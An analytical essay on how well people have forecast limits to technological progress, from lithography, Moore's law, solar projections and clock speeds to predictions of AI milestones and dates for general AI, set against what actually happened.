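Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the line width as a margin for error. With k₁ at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of depth of focus to line width equal to 0.5 divided by the numerical aperture. This ratio falls to 3 when the aperture reaches 0.167. The limit therefore depended on how much margin chipmakers needed, as well as on optics.

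All three restrictions on lens size weakened. The aligners of the 1970s, the machines that position the mask and project its image, used mirrors, which are hard to build with larger apertures. Manufacturers switched to glass lenses, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon learned to make much bigger ones. Chipmakers also improved process control until they could work with a depth of focus about equal to the line width, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better coatings and process control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture of 0.5 and a k₁ of 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 microns at the wavelength the experts had assumed, a sixth of the supposed limit.

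Henderson argues that people in the industry had taken lenses, coatings and customers' needs for granted for so long that they mistook current performance for an absolute limit. The formula was correct, but they had treated two of its three terms as almost fixed.

The mistaken belief that optical lithography was near its limit led people to expect its rivals too soon. A trade magazine called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir" in 1982, and IBM spent over a billion dollars on it. The first X-ray machines were supposed to print lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but as optical machines improved, X-ray machines had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying. Engineers struggled to make accurate enough masks. Henderson cites older cases in which an established technology improved sharply after a rival appeared, including gas lighting, which became so efficient that it nearly bankrupted Edison's electric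 company.

By 1994, industry experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns, which optical lithography would reach in three or four years at the rate it was then improving. By 1999, chipmakers were selling 0.18-micron chips made with ordinary optical lithography. They later used light with a wavelength of 0.193 microns, put water between the lens and the wafer, and printed lines about 0.04 microns wide. Extreme ultraviolet light, which needs mirrors instead of lenses because glass absorbs it, replaced this method for the finest features only around 2019.

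### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, reviewed his predictions in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). In 1965 he predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would double every year for ten years, reaching about 64,000. The most complex chip on his 1975 chart had about 32,000, so his prediction was too high by only one doubling.

In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted that growth in the number of components on a chip would slow to a doubling every two years. He attributed past growth to three sources: larger chips, finer lines, and what he called "cleverness", such as removing unused space between components. The newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, had almost no unused space left, so he expected further growth to come only from larger chips and finer lines, which could continue to improve as before.

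Moore correctly predicted the slowdown but expected it to start later than it did. He knew that Intel was about to release two larger memory chips of the new kind, so he predicted another five years of yearly doubling. Then engineers discovered that radiation from the packaging material corrupted the stored data, and Intel never brought the chips to market. The slowdown began immediately, as his calculation had implied. Moore concluded that he would have done better if he had known less about forthcoming products.

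In 1995 he predicted another limit. He had trouble believing that conventional optics would work comfortably at 0.18 microns, and he saw no way to go further with them because almost every material absorbs shorter wavelengths. He admitted that some in the industry had said the same about one micron, but thought the obstacle was more fundamental this time. The obstacle did eventually stop conventional optics, but only when lines were less than a quarter of 0.18 microns wide.

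Moore was more successful with an economic limit. Semiconductor sales were about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986, and on the trend at the time they would reach 1 per cent around 2005, 10 per cent around 2025 and 100 per cent by the middle of the century. He said that much more than 1 per cent would surprise him, since even the car industry had never come close to that. In 2024, semiconductor sales were about $630 billion, or roughly 0.6 per cent of world output. An industry's share of the economy cannot exceed 100 per cent, and Moore could compare semiconductors with other large industries, which suggested a much lower limit.

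People have continued to announce the end of Moore's law. In 2022, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared it dead, while Intel's chief executive insisted that it was alive. Such claims are hard to score because, as Moore observed, people use the term for almost any trend in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the law has ended and both be right. Huang meant that new chips were no longer becoming much cheaper to make, but the number of components has kept rising. A single piece of silicon in Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor holds about 104 billion transistors, a doubling roughly every 2.3 years since Moore's 32,000 components in 1975.

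### Solar power

The solar projections mentioned earlier, in which growth was always about to level out, come from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten misnames the agency the World Energy Organization. *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (pv magazine, 2020) includes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations. The projection in each new edition of the *Outlook* starts from a higher level because installations have risen, but is again roughly flat from there.

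The International Energy Agency's 2015 *World Energy Outlook*, for instance, reported that the world had added 130 gigawatts of renewable power of all kinds in 2014. Its main scenario kept additions at 144 gigawatts a year until 2040, according to RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015). The 2018 edition showed yearly solar additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2024, the world added 593 gigawatts of solar power, more than six times the figure given for 2035.

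Lopez, Keiner and Breyer studied the editions from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency had been largely accurate about total energy demand but had underestimated renewables, solar power most of all. They favour a fully renewable energy system and want the agency to publish more ambitious scenarios, but the gap between its figures and what was actually installed doesn't depend on that view. Even in the 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, yearly solar additions peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040, only slightly above the 2024 level.

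The IEA replies that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports that the 2025 edition says none of its scenarios should be regarded as a forecast. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* adds that the agency doesn't want people to treat its Current Policies Scenario even as "business as usual". The main scenario in the older editions, New Policies, assumed that policy would stay roughly constant, with governments renewing measures when they expired. Government support that was stronger than assumed could therefore explain some of the gap.

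The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey questions whether constant policy would produce a flat line. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, he notes that solar panels have become 20 to 25 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had installed about 500 gigawatts by the end of 2018. Adding 100 gigawatts a year for two decades would bring the total to 2,500, or 2.3 doublings, and reduce costs by 40 to 50 per cent. Panels that much cheaper should sell in greater numbers. Koomey also asks why keeping policies that had produced a decade of rapid growth would suddenly produce none. He suspects that the agency's model contains arbitrary limits on how much solar and wind power an electricity grid can take, as he and his colleagues had found for wind power in a US government model.

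The agency also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable energy, which it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found the same fault in these, with growth falling in the first year and then continuing at a steady, lower rate. By 2022, the agency was forecasting 76 per cent more growth than it had two years earlier (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*). The agency attributed that revision to new government policies. That may explain one year, but it does not explain why growth had continued in earlier years when the forecasts showed it slowing. Since all these projections came from one agency, they count as a single case.

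### Birth rates

Astral Codex Ten finds a similar pattern in United Nations projections for countries with declining birth rates. The projections repeatedly show the birth rate soon leveling off at a lower limit, but it keeps falling at about the same pace.

The UN's demographers had reasons to expect fertility to stop falling. In the early 2000s they assumed that every country would eventually move towards 1.85 children per woman. Since 2010 they have used a statistical model based partly on countries where fertility fell very low and then recovered. In Russia, for example, it rose from about 1.2 children per woman in 1999 to about 1.8 in 2015, before falling again. But these recoveries did not show when, or at what level, fertility would stop falling in other countries. South Korea's fertility fell to 0.72 in 2023 and rose to 0.75 in 2024, while according to Astral Codex Ten, birth rates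 in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

The birth-rate case is weaker evidence of bias than the solar case because Astral Codex Ten chose countries where birth rates had declined. A projection of recovery will always look bad in a country where the decline continued.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it can take each second. Intel's fastest processor ran at 200 megahertz (million steps a second) in 1995 and at 3,800 megahertz by the end of 2004, a 19-fold increase in nine years. The rise then almost stopped, and the fastest desktop processors of 2023 reached about 6,000 megahertz in short bursts, 1.6 times the 2004 figure.

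Engineers could see this coming because they understood how processors produce heat. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose a manufacturer makes every dimension 30 per cent smaller, so that C falls to 0.7 of its old value, the area is halved and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. If V also falls to 0.7, each transistor uses half as much power in half the area, and the chip gets no hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out this rule in 1974. It is why Moore could say in 1995 that making things smaller improved speed, power consumption and cost all at once.

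If a transistor shrinks to half its area but the voltage stays the same, it uses as much power as before, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. By the early 2000s, manufacturers could no longer reduce the voltage much. Transistors designed for a lower voltage leak more current when switched off, about tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold at which they turn on. The thermal energy of electrons causes this increase, so manufacturers could not avoid it by improving the same kind of transistor.

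In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, on current trends, processors would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Intel still planned a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, which it canceled only in October 2004. The company then put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Computing continued to improve, although programmers had to split their programs' work among the cores to benefit.

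### Airspeed

The first airspeed limit that engineers predicted was for piston engines. Henderson mentions the historian Edward Constant's work on how aerospace engineers used basic physics to foresee this limit. Propellers become much less efficient as their tips approach the speed of sound. A piston-engined aircraft set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, and fifty years later the record for that type was only about 850 km/h. The engineers were right about the limit, and because they foresaw it, they started work on the jet engine before they reached it.

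The present record of about 3,530 km/h dates from July 1976 and belongs to the SR-71, an American spy plane. Astral Codex Ten attributes it to ramjets, which compress incoming air using only the aircraft's own speed, but the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. The main difficulty was heat. When fast-moving air is brought to a stop at an engine's inlet, its temperature rises to about

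T · (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is about −56°C, this gives 118°C at twice the speed of sound and about 420°C at the SR-71's record speed. The engine's limit at that point was 427°C. Flying 10 per cent faster would have added about another 100°C.

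The SR-71's speed record is only for aircraft that take off under their own power. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. Engineers could probably have built a qualifying aircraft faster than the SR-71, but no government was willing to pay for it, and satellites had reduced the need for a faster spy plane. Astral Codex Ten doesn't name anyone who predicted that the record would last, so it is an example of a limit that held, but not of a successful forecast.

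### What separated the limits that held?

The table lists the main cases. They are not a random sample, so the proportion that failed does not show how often such claims fail in general.

| Claimed or actual limit | What it depended on | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928: life expectancy of 64.75 | The lowest death rates he thought possible | Women in New Zealand had already passed it |
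| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990: 35 more years at age 50 | No breakthrough in controlling ageing | Japanese women passed it in 1996 |
| Industry experts, from 1977: optical lines of 1.44 microns | Existing lenses, coatings and customers' needs | Passed in the 1980s |
| Moore, 1995: optical lines of about 0.18 microns | Materials that absorb short wavelengths | Passed; later lines were about 0.04 microns |
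| IEA scenario, 2018: solar additions of 90 gigawatts in 2035 | Roughly constant policy | 593 gigawatts added in 2024 |
| UN projections: falling birth rates soon level out | Recoveries in other countries | Many declines continued |
| Moore, 1975: components stop doubling every year | One source of progress had run out | Held, sooner than he expected |
| Moore, 1995: chip sales not much over 1% of world output | The size of other industries | Held at least until 2024 |
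| Gelsinger, 2001: clock speeds cannot keep rising as before | Heat and leakage in all conventional transistors | Held from about 2005 |
| Prewar engineers: piston aircraft near their top speed | Propellers near the speed of sound | Held, but jets went faster |
| Airspeed record of 3,530 km/h, 1976 | Engine heat and lack of demand | Still stands |

The most useful difference is how many designs a limit covered. The lithography experts had calculated a limit for one arrangement of lenses, coatings and manufacturing methods, and engineers could change each of these separately. The limit on clock speeds applied to every conventional transistor. No limit in the table covers every possible design, and a switch that worked on a different principle could overcome even the limit on clock speeds. Raising clock speeds was also only one way to get more computing, just as propellers were only one way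 to fly.

A limit on one design can last for decades if nobody has a good enough reason to pay for a new design. Airlines and air forces wanted to fly faster than propellers allowed, so jets soon replaced them at high speeds, but few customers wanted to fly faster than the SR-71. So a limit can last partly because people believe in it. Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives, which found that companies' predictions of limits could be self-fulfilling when the companies moved money to competing technologies.

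In several of the successful cases, the forecaster could identify a source of progress that was running out. Moore could see that memory chips had no unused space left, and Andrade and colleagues could see that few children were left to save. Both predicted slower progress rather than a complete stop. The solar projections had no such support, since costs were still falling and yearly additions had not slowed when the projected line went flat.

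To predict a limit, a forecaster needs to know both the obstacle and the level at which it will stop progress. In 1995 Moore knew more about chips than almost anyone, had learned from earlier mistakes and correctly identified the absorption of short-wavelength light as the problem, but he had only a general sense of where it would stop conventional optics. By contrast, engineers working on the SR-71 could calculate the air temperature at each speed and compare it with the temperature the engine could withstand.

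## How well have people predicted when machines would reach a given level?

The 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name also made a forecast. The mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

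Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth proposal "wildly inaccurate" but add that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The proposal's prediction is also hard to score because "a significant advance" could mean almost anything. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop a program that proved theorems in logic, which arguably qualifies, but machines that could use language well were more than sixty years away.

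In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Computers took forty years to beat the chess champion, and in 1985 they were still far from doing all human work. Both forecasts were imminent-arrival errors. Simon had written some of the first programs that could reason, and he seems to have expected early progress to continue at the same pace on much harder problems.

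### Chess and Go

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He noted that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old had beaten one of them. He argued that good players sense which part of the board matters instead of working through the possible moves one by one, and he thought digital computers could not do this. Two years later he lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

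Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the programs that existed when he wrote. That is a fair defence of his remark about amateur chess, but he also assumed that a machine would have to think like a good human player to play well, which implied that programs relying on search would remain weak. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won largely by search, examining about 200 million positions a second.

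Armstrong and colleagues still call Dreyfus's work "very prescient" because he saw that AI researchers were badly underestimating the difficulty of their task. They point out that the experts at Dartmouth should, by any reasonable standard, have been more reliable than an outside philosopher, but Dreyfus was more reliable than they were. He was right about the pace of progress for decades, although he was wrong about what search could achieve in chess.

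The chess master David Levy avoided this problem by setting a deadline. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and lost to a program called Deep Thought in 1989. He was as sceptical as Dreyfus about the programs of the 1960s, but he predicted only how fast they would improve.

Go seemed much harder for computers than chess. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a formula for judging who was ahead. Soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. He observed that a beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. In March 2016, less than 19 years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one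 of the world's best players, by four games to one. It had learned to judge positions without a hand-written formula, by studying records of human games and playing against itself.

Hut was correct about the programs of 1997, but he judged future programs by the methods of the time. Even specialists found it difficult to forecast a few years ahead. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a program would beat the top players in about ten years.

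| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | By 1985 | Not reached |
| Levy, 1968: no computer beats him in a match | Not before 1978 | 1989 |
| Hut, 1997: a computer beats the best at Go | Perhaps 2097 or later | 2016 |
| Coulom, 2014: a computer beats the best at Go | About 2024 | 2016 |

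The early forecast for chess was thirty years too soon, and the 1997 forecast for Go was about eighty years too late. But people remember these forecasts partly because they were so wrong, so the two examples can't show which error is more common.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger and less selective collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had systematically searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human-level abilities.

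Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median for a group of experts, and any year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent probability. He left the dates unchanged for predictions of machines slightly below or far above human level, because there were about as many of one kind as the other. He also labelled each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

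Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). Simon's prediction of twenty years would fall in the same band. Many of the experts' dates were more than fifty years apart, so most of them must be badly wrong whenever such a machine arrives. Armstrong and Sotala found no visible difference in performance between experts and non-experts.

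Any set of forecasts will cluster somewhere, and Armstrong and Sotala call this cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer its range. A cluster that stayed the same number of years away as the decades passed would be much more suspicious. Forecasters with good evidence for a breakthrough in 2030 should have said it was sixty years away in 1970 and twenty years away in 2010. If they said twenty both times, the date they predicted would depend on when they made the forecast instead of on evidence about the technology.

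Armstrong and Sotala examined 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI funding in the 1980s and 1990s. The gaps between when these predictions were made and the dates they gave were strikingly similar to the gaps in the other predictions. But only predictions for dates before 2012 could have counted as failed, so a sixty-year forecast made in 1970 could not be among the 15. The failed group was therefore bound to contain short forecasts, which makes the similarity less impressive than it looks.

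The method may also have strengthened the cluster, because a forecaster who said "between ten and thirty years" counts as having said 20. "Within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint of 15 or a single date 30 years away, and Armstrong had to decide which from the context. He published the data so other people could make their own estimates. The 95 dates leave out everyone who said AI was impossible, so they cannot measure premature-limit errors.

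Armstrong and Sotala describe a common explanation for why forecasters favour predictions of about twenty years. Such a prediction gives the forecaster credit for working on something that will soon matter, but they will have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. A forecaster who responds to this incentive would keep predicting twenty years even if they judged the technology accurately.

### The Maes–Garreau claim

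Another popular explanation is that people predict AI within their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them from death. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) traces the idea to Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. Several of her colleagues expected superhuman AI to let people copy a human mind into a computer. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would happen and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for all of them.

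Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data, so Kelly collected predictions himself. He found that about half of the forecasters expected superhuman AI within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100. The journalist Joel Garreau had suggested that predictions about other technologies follow the same pattern, and Kelly named the law after Maes and Garreau. It holds that most of the favourable predictions about technology will be for dates within the forecaster's lifetime.

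Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters expected AI to arrive at about the time of their own deaths. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts strongly against the pattern that Maes reported. But Kelly's law requires only that the predicted date come before the forecaster's death. A person who expects to live another forty years and predicts AI in ten would fit Kelly's law, even though the prediction falls outside the five-year range.

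Kelly's own data give his law little support, since only half of the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime, and that count assumes a lifespan of 100 years, which few people reach. Even if most predictions did fall within a lifetime, there might be a simpler reason. If everyone predicted AI in twenty years, regardless of age, a forty-year-old who expected to live to eighty would predict it within their lifetime. Since many forecasters are younger than sixty, the law could hold without anyone hoping for immortality. Evidence that lifespan matters would have to show that older forecasters give nearer dates than younger ones.

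### Recent forecasts of test results

Forecasters now often predict scores on specific tests by specific dates, making predictions that can be checked within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

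Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Language models also scored higher than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7 per cent chance and experts 24.6 per cent.

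A 2.3 per cent forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. An uninformed guess of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. However, the four results are not independent failures, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. The olympiad forecast was also about timing. Someone who saw no limit to what machines could do, but was certain they would first win gold in 2027, would have given them almost no chance of winning it by 2025.

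The institute has since started a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. About half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median hides a wide range of views.

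In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent on one set of problems, about five years ahead of the forecast. The institute concludes that the median expert is probably substantially underestimating progress.

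A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while a score of 14 per cent would mean solving about two. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, two of them the same one. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about once in twenty attempts. The forecast was also for the best score on any set, which made a high score by chance more likely. The median expert's figure for 2026 was too low, but the result is weaker evidence about the model's ability than the gap between 14 and 33 per cent suggests.

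The panel has also forecast the *80% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it. The highest figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours and members of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

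The experts had forecast slightly more than one doubling in eight months, and that single measurement accounted for nearly all of the increase. Since the record cannot fall, the median expert's forecast can now prove roughly right or too low, but not much too high. METR was adding a model that Anthropic had already built, so the result does not mean that eight months of progress happened in 18 days.

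Not every group has underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. They were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Most worked or had studied in the field, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
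|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

These forecasters expected very large gains in one year and were about right on two of the tests. Their starting scores were partly out of date, because OpenAI's o3 model had already been reported to score 24 per cent on FrontierMath and 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, some of those who explained their answers ignored the trend and said only that the test looked hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores.

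The forecasters overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty problems may explain some of the shortfall, although Epoch AI doubted that they had held scores down. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that at least 59 per cent of the 138 problems it checked could reject correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark.

People who expected general AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the survey. The whole group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the figure reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 per cent when the result was about 0.6 per cent.

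### Dates for general AI

Nobody can score a forecast that general AI will arrive in 2047 until that year, or until general AI arrives, if it arrives sooner. The only evidence available now is how the predicted dates have changed.

The best-known series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who have published at major AI conferences. It asks when there will be an even chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, report that the median date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In a later survey, the median was 2042.

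Between 2022 and 2023, the median date that researchers in these surveys gave for AI went from 38 years away to 24. If they had simply kept expecting AI in the same number of years, the date would have moved one year later. Either they were too pessimistic in 2022 or they were too easily impressed in 2023, when ChatGPT had just become famous, and we cannot yet tell which.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people publish and update predictions, have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for general AI there and in similar places fell from about fifty years away to about five by 2025. The median date for what Metaculus calls "weakly general AI" then moved later. On 26 July 2026, the site listed it as August 2028, and the median for a more demanding version as October 2032. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by contrast, the AI Futures Project says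 its own dates have moved slightly earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that general AI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for the date of agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25 per cent chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

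Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives a 40 per cent chance of general AI by 2050 and a 60 per cent chance by 2065, so the experts' even-odds date is about 2057 rather than 2050. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. The experts were also forecasting agreement among panel members, which might come some years after the technology.

The participants' record on test scores does not show whether these dates are too late. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks. A forecaster may also expect rapid gains on tests while believing that the tests leave out important skills. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize. He has argued that general AI is decades away, partly because he doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to it, so high scores would not refute his view.

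### General AI is not one threshold

These forecasts are difficult to compare because they set different standards for what a machine must do. AI Impacts asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system to beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's weakly general system has to pass four tests, including a version of Turing's imitation game and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

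Machines can reach human level at different tasks decades apart, as they did in chess and Go. The date for "every task" is the year machines master the last one, while the date for "half of all tasks" is the median year. Suppose that machines master nine tasks out of ten by 2030 and the tenth in 2070. Two forecasters who agree about every task could still date general AI forty years apart, with one choosing 2030 because their definition requires 90 per cent of tasks and the other choosing 2070 because theirs requires all of them.

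The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording matters. Researchers gave 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. These answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anybody would adopt it. They also report that different ways of asking about the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecast changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

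A precise definition can cause problems too. Metaculus's version of the imitation game refers to a contest that last took place in 2019. A system might have the abilities it needs for years before anyone runs all four tests on it, and forecasters who realise this should give a later date. So the recent move to later dates may reflect doubts about how soon the tests will be run, as well as doubts about AI.

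Old forecasts can be even harder to interpret. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted when computers would match the processing power of a human brain. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises this forecast and later forecasts of AI based on comparisons with biology. Readers disagreed about what Moravec had meant. Some thought he had predicted only when people could buy the hardware: before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer, and by 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. Another reader pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" and read it as a forecast of human-level machines by 2028. Engineers had built the supercomputers by 2010, but 2028 has not yet arrived.

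Even Turing's carefully defined threshold caused an argument when a machine first seemed to pass it. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges in a London contest that it was human, slightly more than Turing had required. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. Many researchers did not accept the result, which came 64 years after Turing's prediction rather than the roughly fifty he had expected. By 2025, language models were passing five-minute tests much more convincingly.

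This doesn't excuse every forecast, since forecasters can choose one definition and keep to it. People disagree even when they do. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Presence bias, overconfidence or bad definitions?

Unclear thresholds can explain the argument about Moravec and some of the differences between predicted dates for general AI, but not the mistaken predictions about chess, Go and the mathematics olympiad, where the criteria for success were reasonably clear.

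Presence bias seems to fit many of the recent errors, since forecasters expected AI to stay closer to its level at the time than it did. But participants in the same 2022 tournament greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, which is evidence against presence bias. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. These forecasts were five and nearly six doublings too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

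The participants expected too little of AI and too much of carbon capture. People who always gave too much weight to the present would have underestimated both, so these errors suggest that the participants misjudged how each field would develop. Presence bias could still have affected the AI forecasts alone, but nobody has shown why it would affect one technology and not the other.

Ordinary overconfidence accounts for both the predictions that were too early and those that were too late. Armstrong and Sotala argue that we should expect poor forecasts of AI because the task lacks the conditions in which experts usually develop good judgement. Most importantly, forecasters get no feedback, since nobody has yet built the machine they are asked about. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new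 insight. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. If general AI needs new insights, the range of plausible dates is very wide. A forecaster who assumes it needs only more computing power has to show why.

Simple rules are a useful check on this overconfidence. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so their accuracy does not show that "no change" was a good forecast for AI. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

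The dates for general AI are better evidence for presence bias, because a cluster of them falls 16 to 25 years after the forecast, whenever it was made. But the cluster includes only about a third of the predictions, and the career incentive explains it equally well. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to follow the same forecasters for decades and compare their published dates with their private ones, or with bets.

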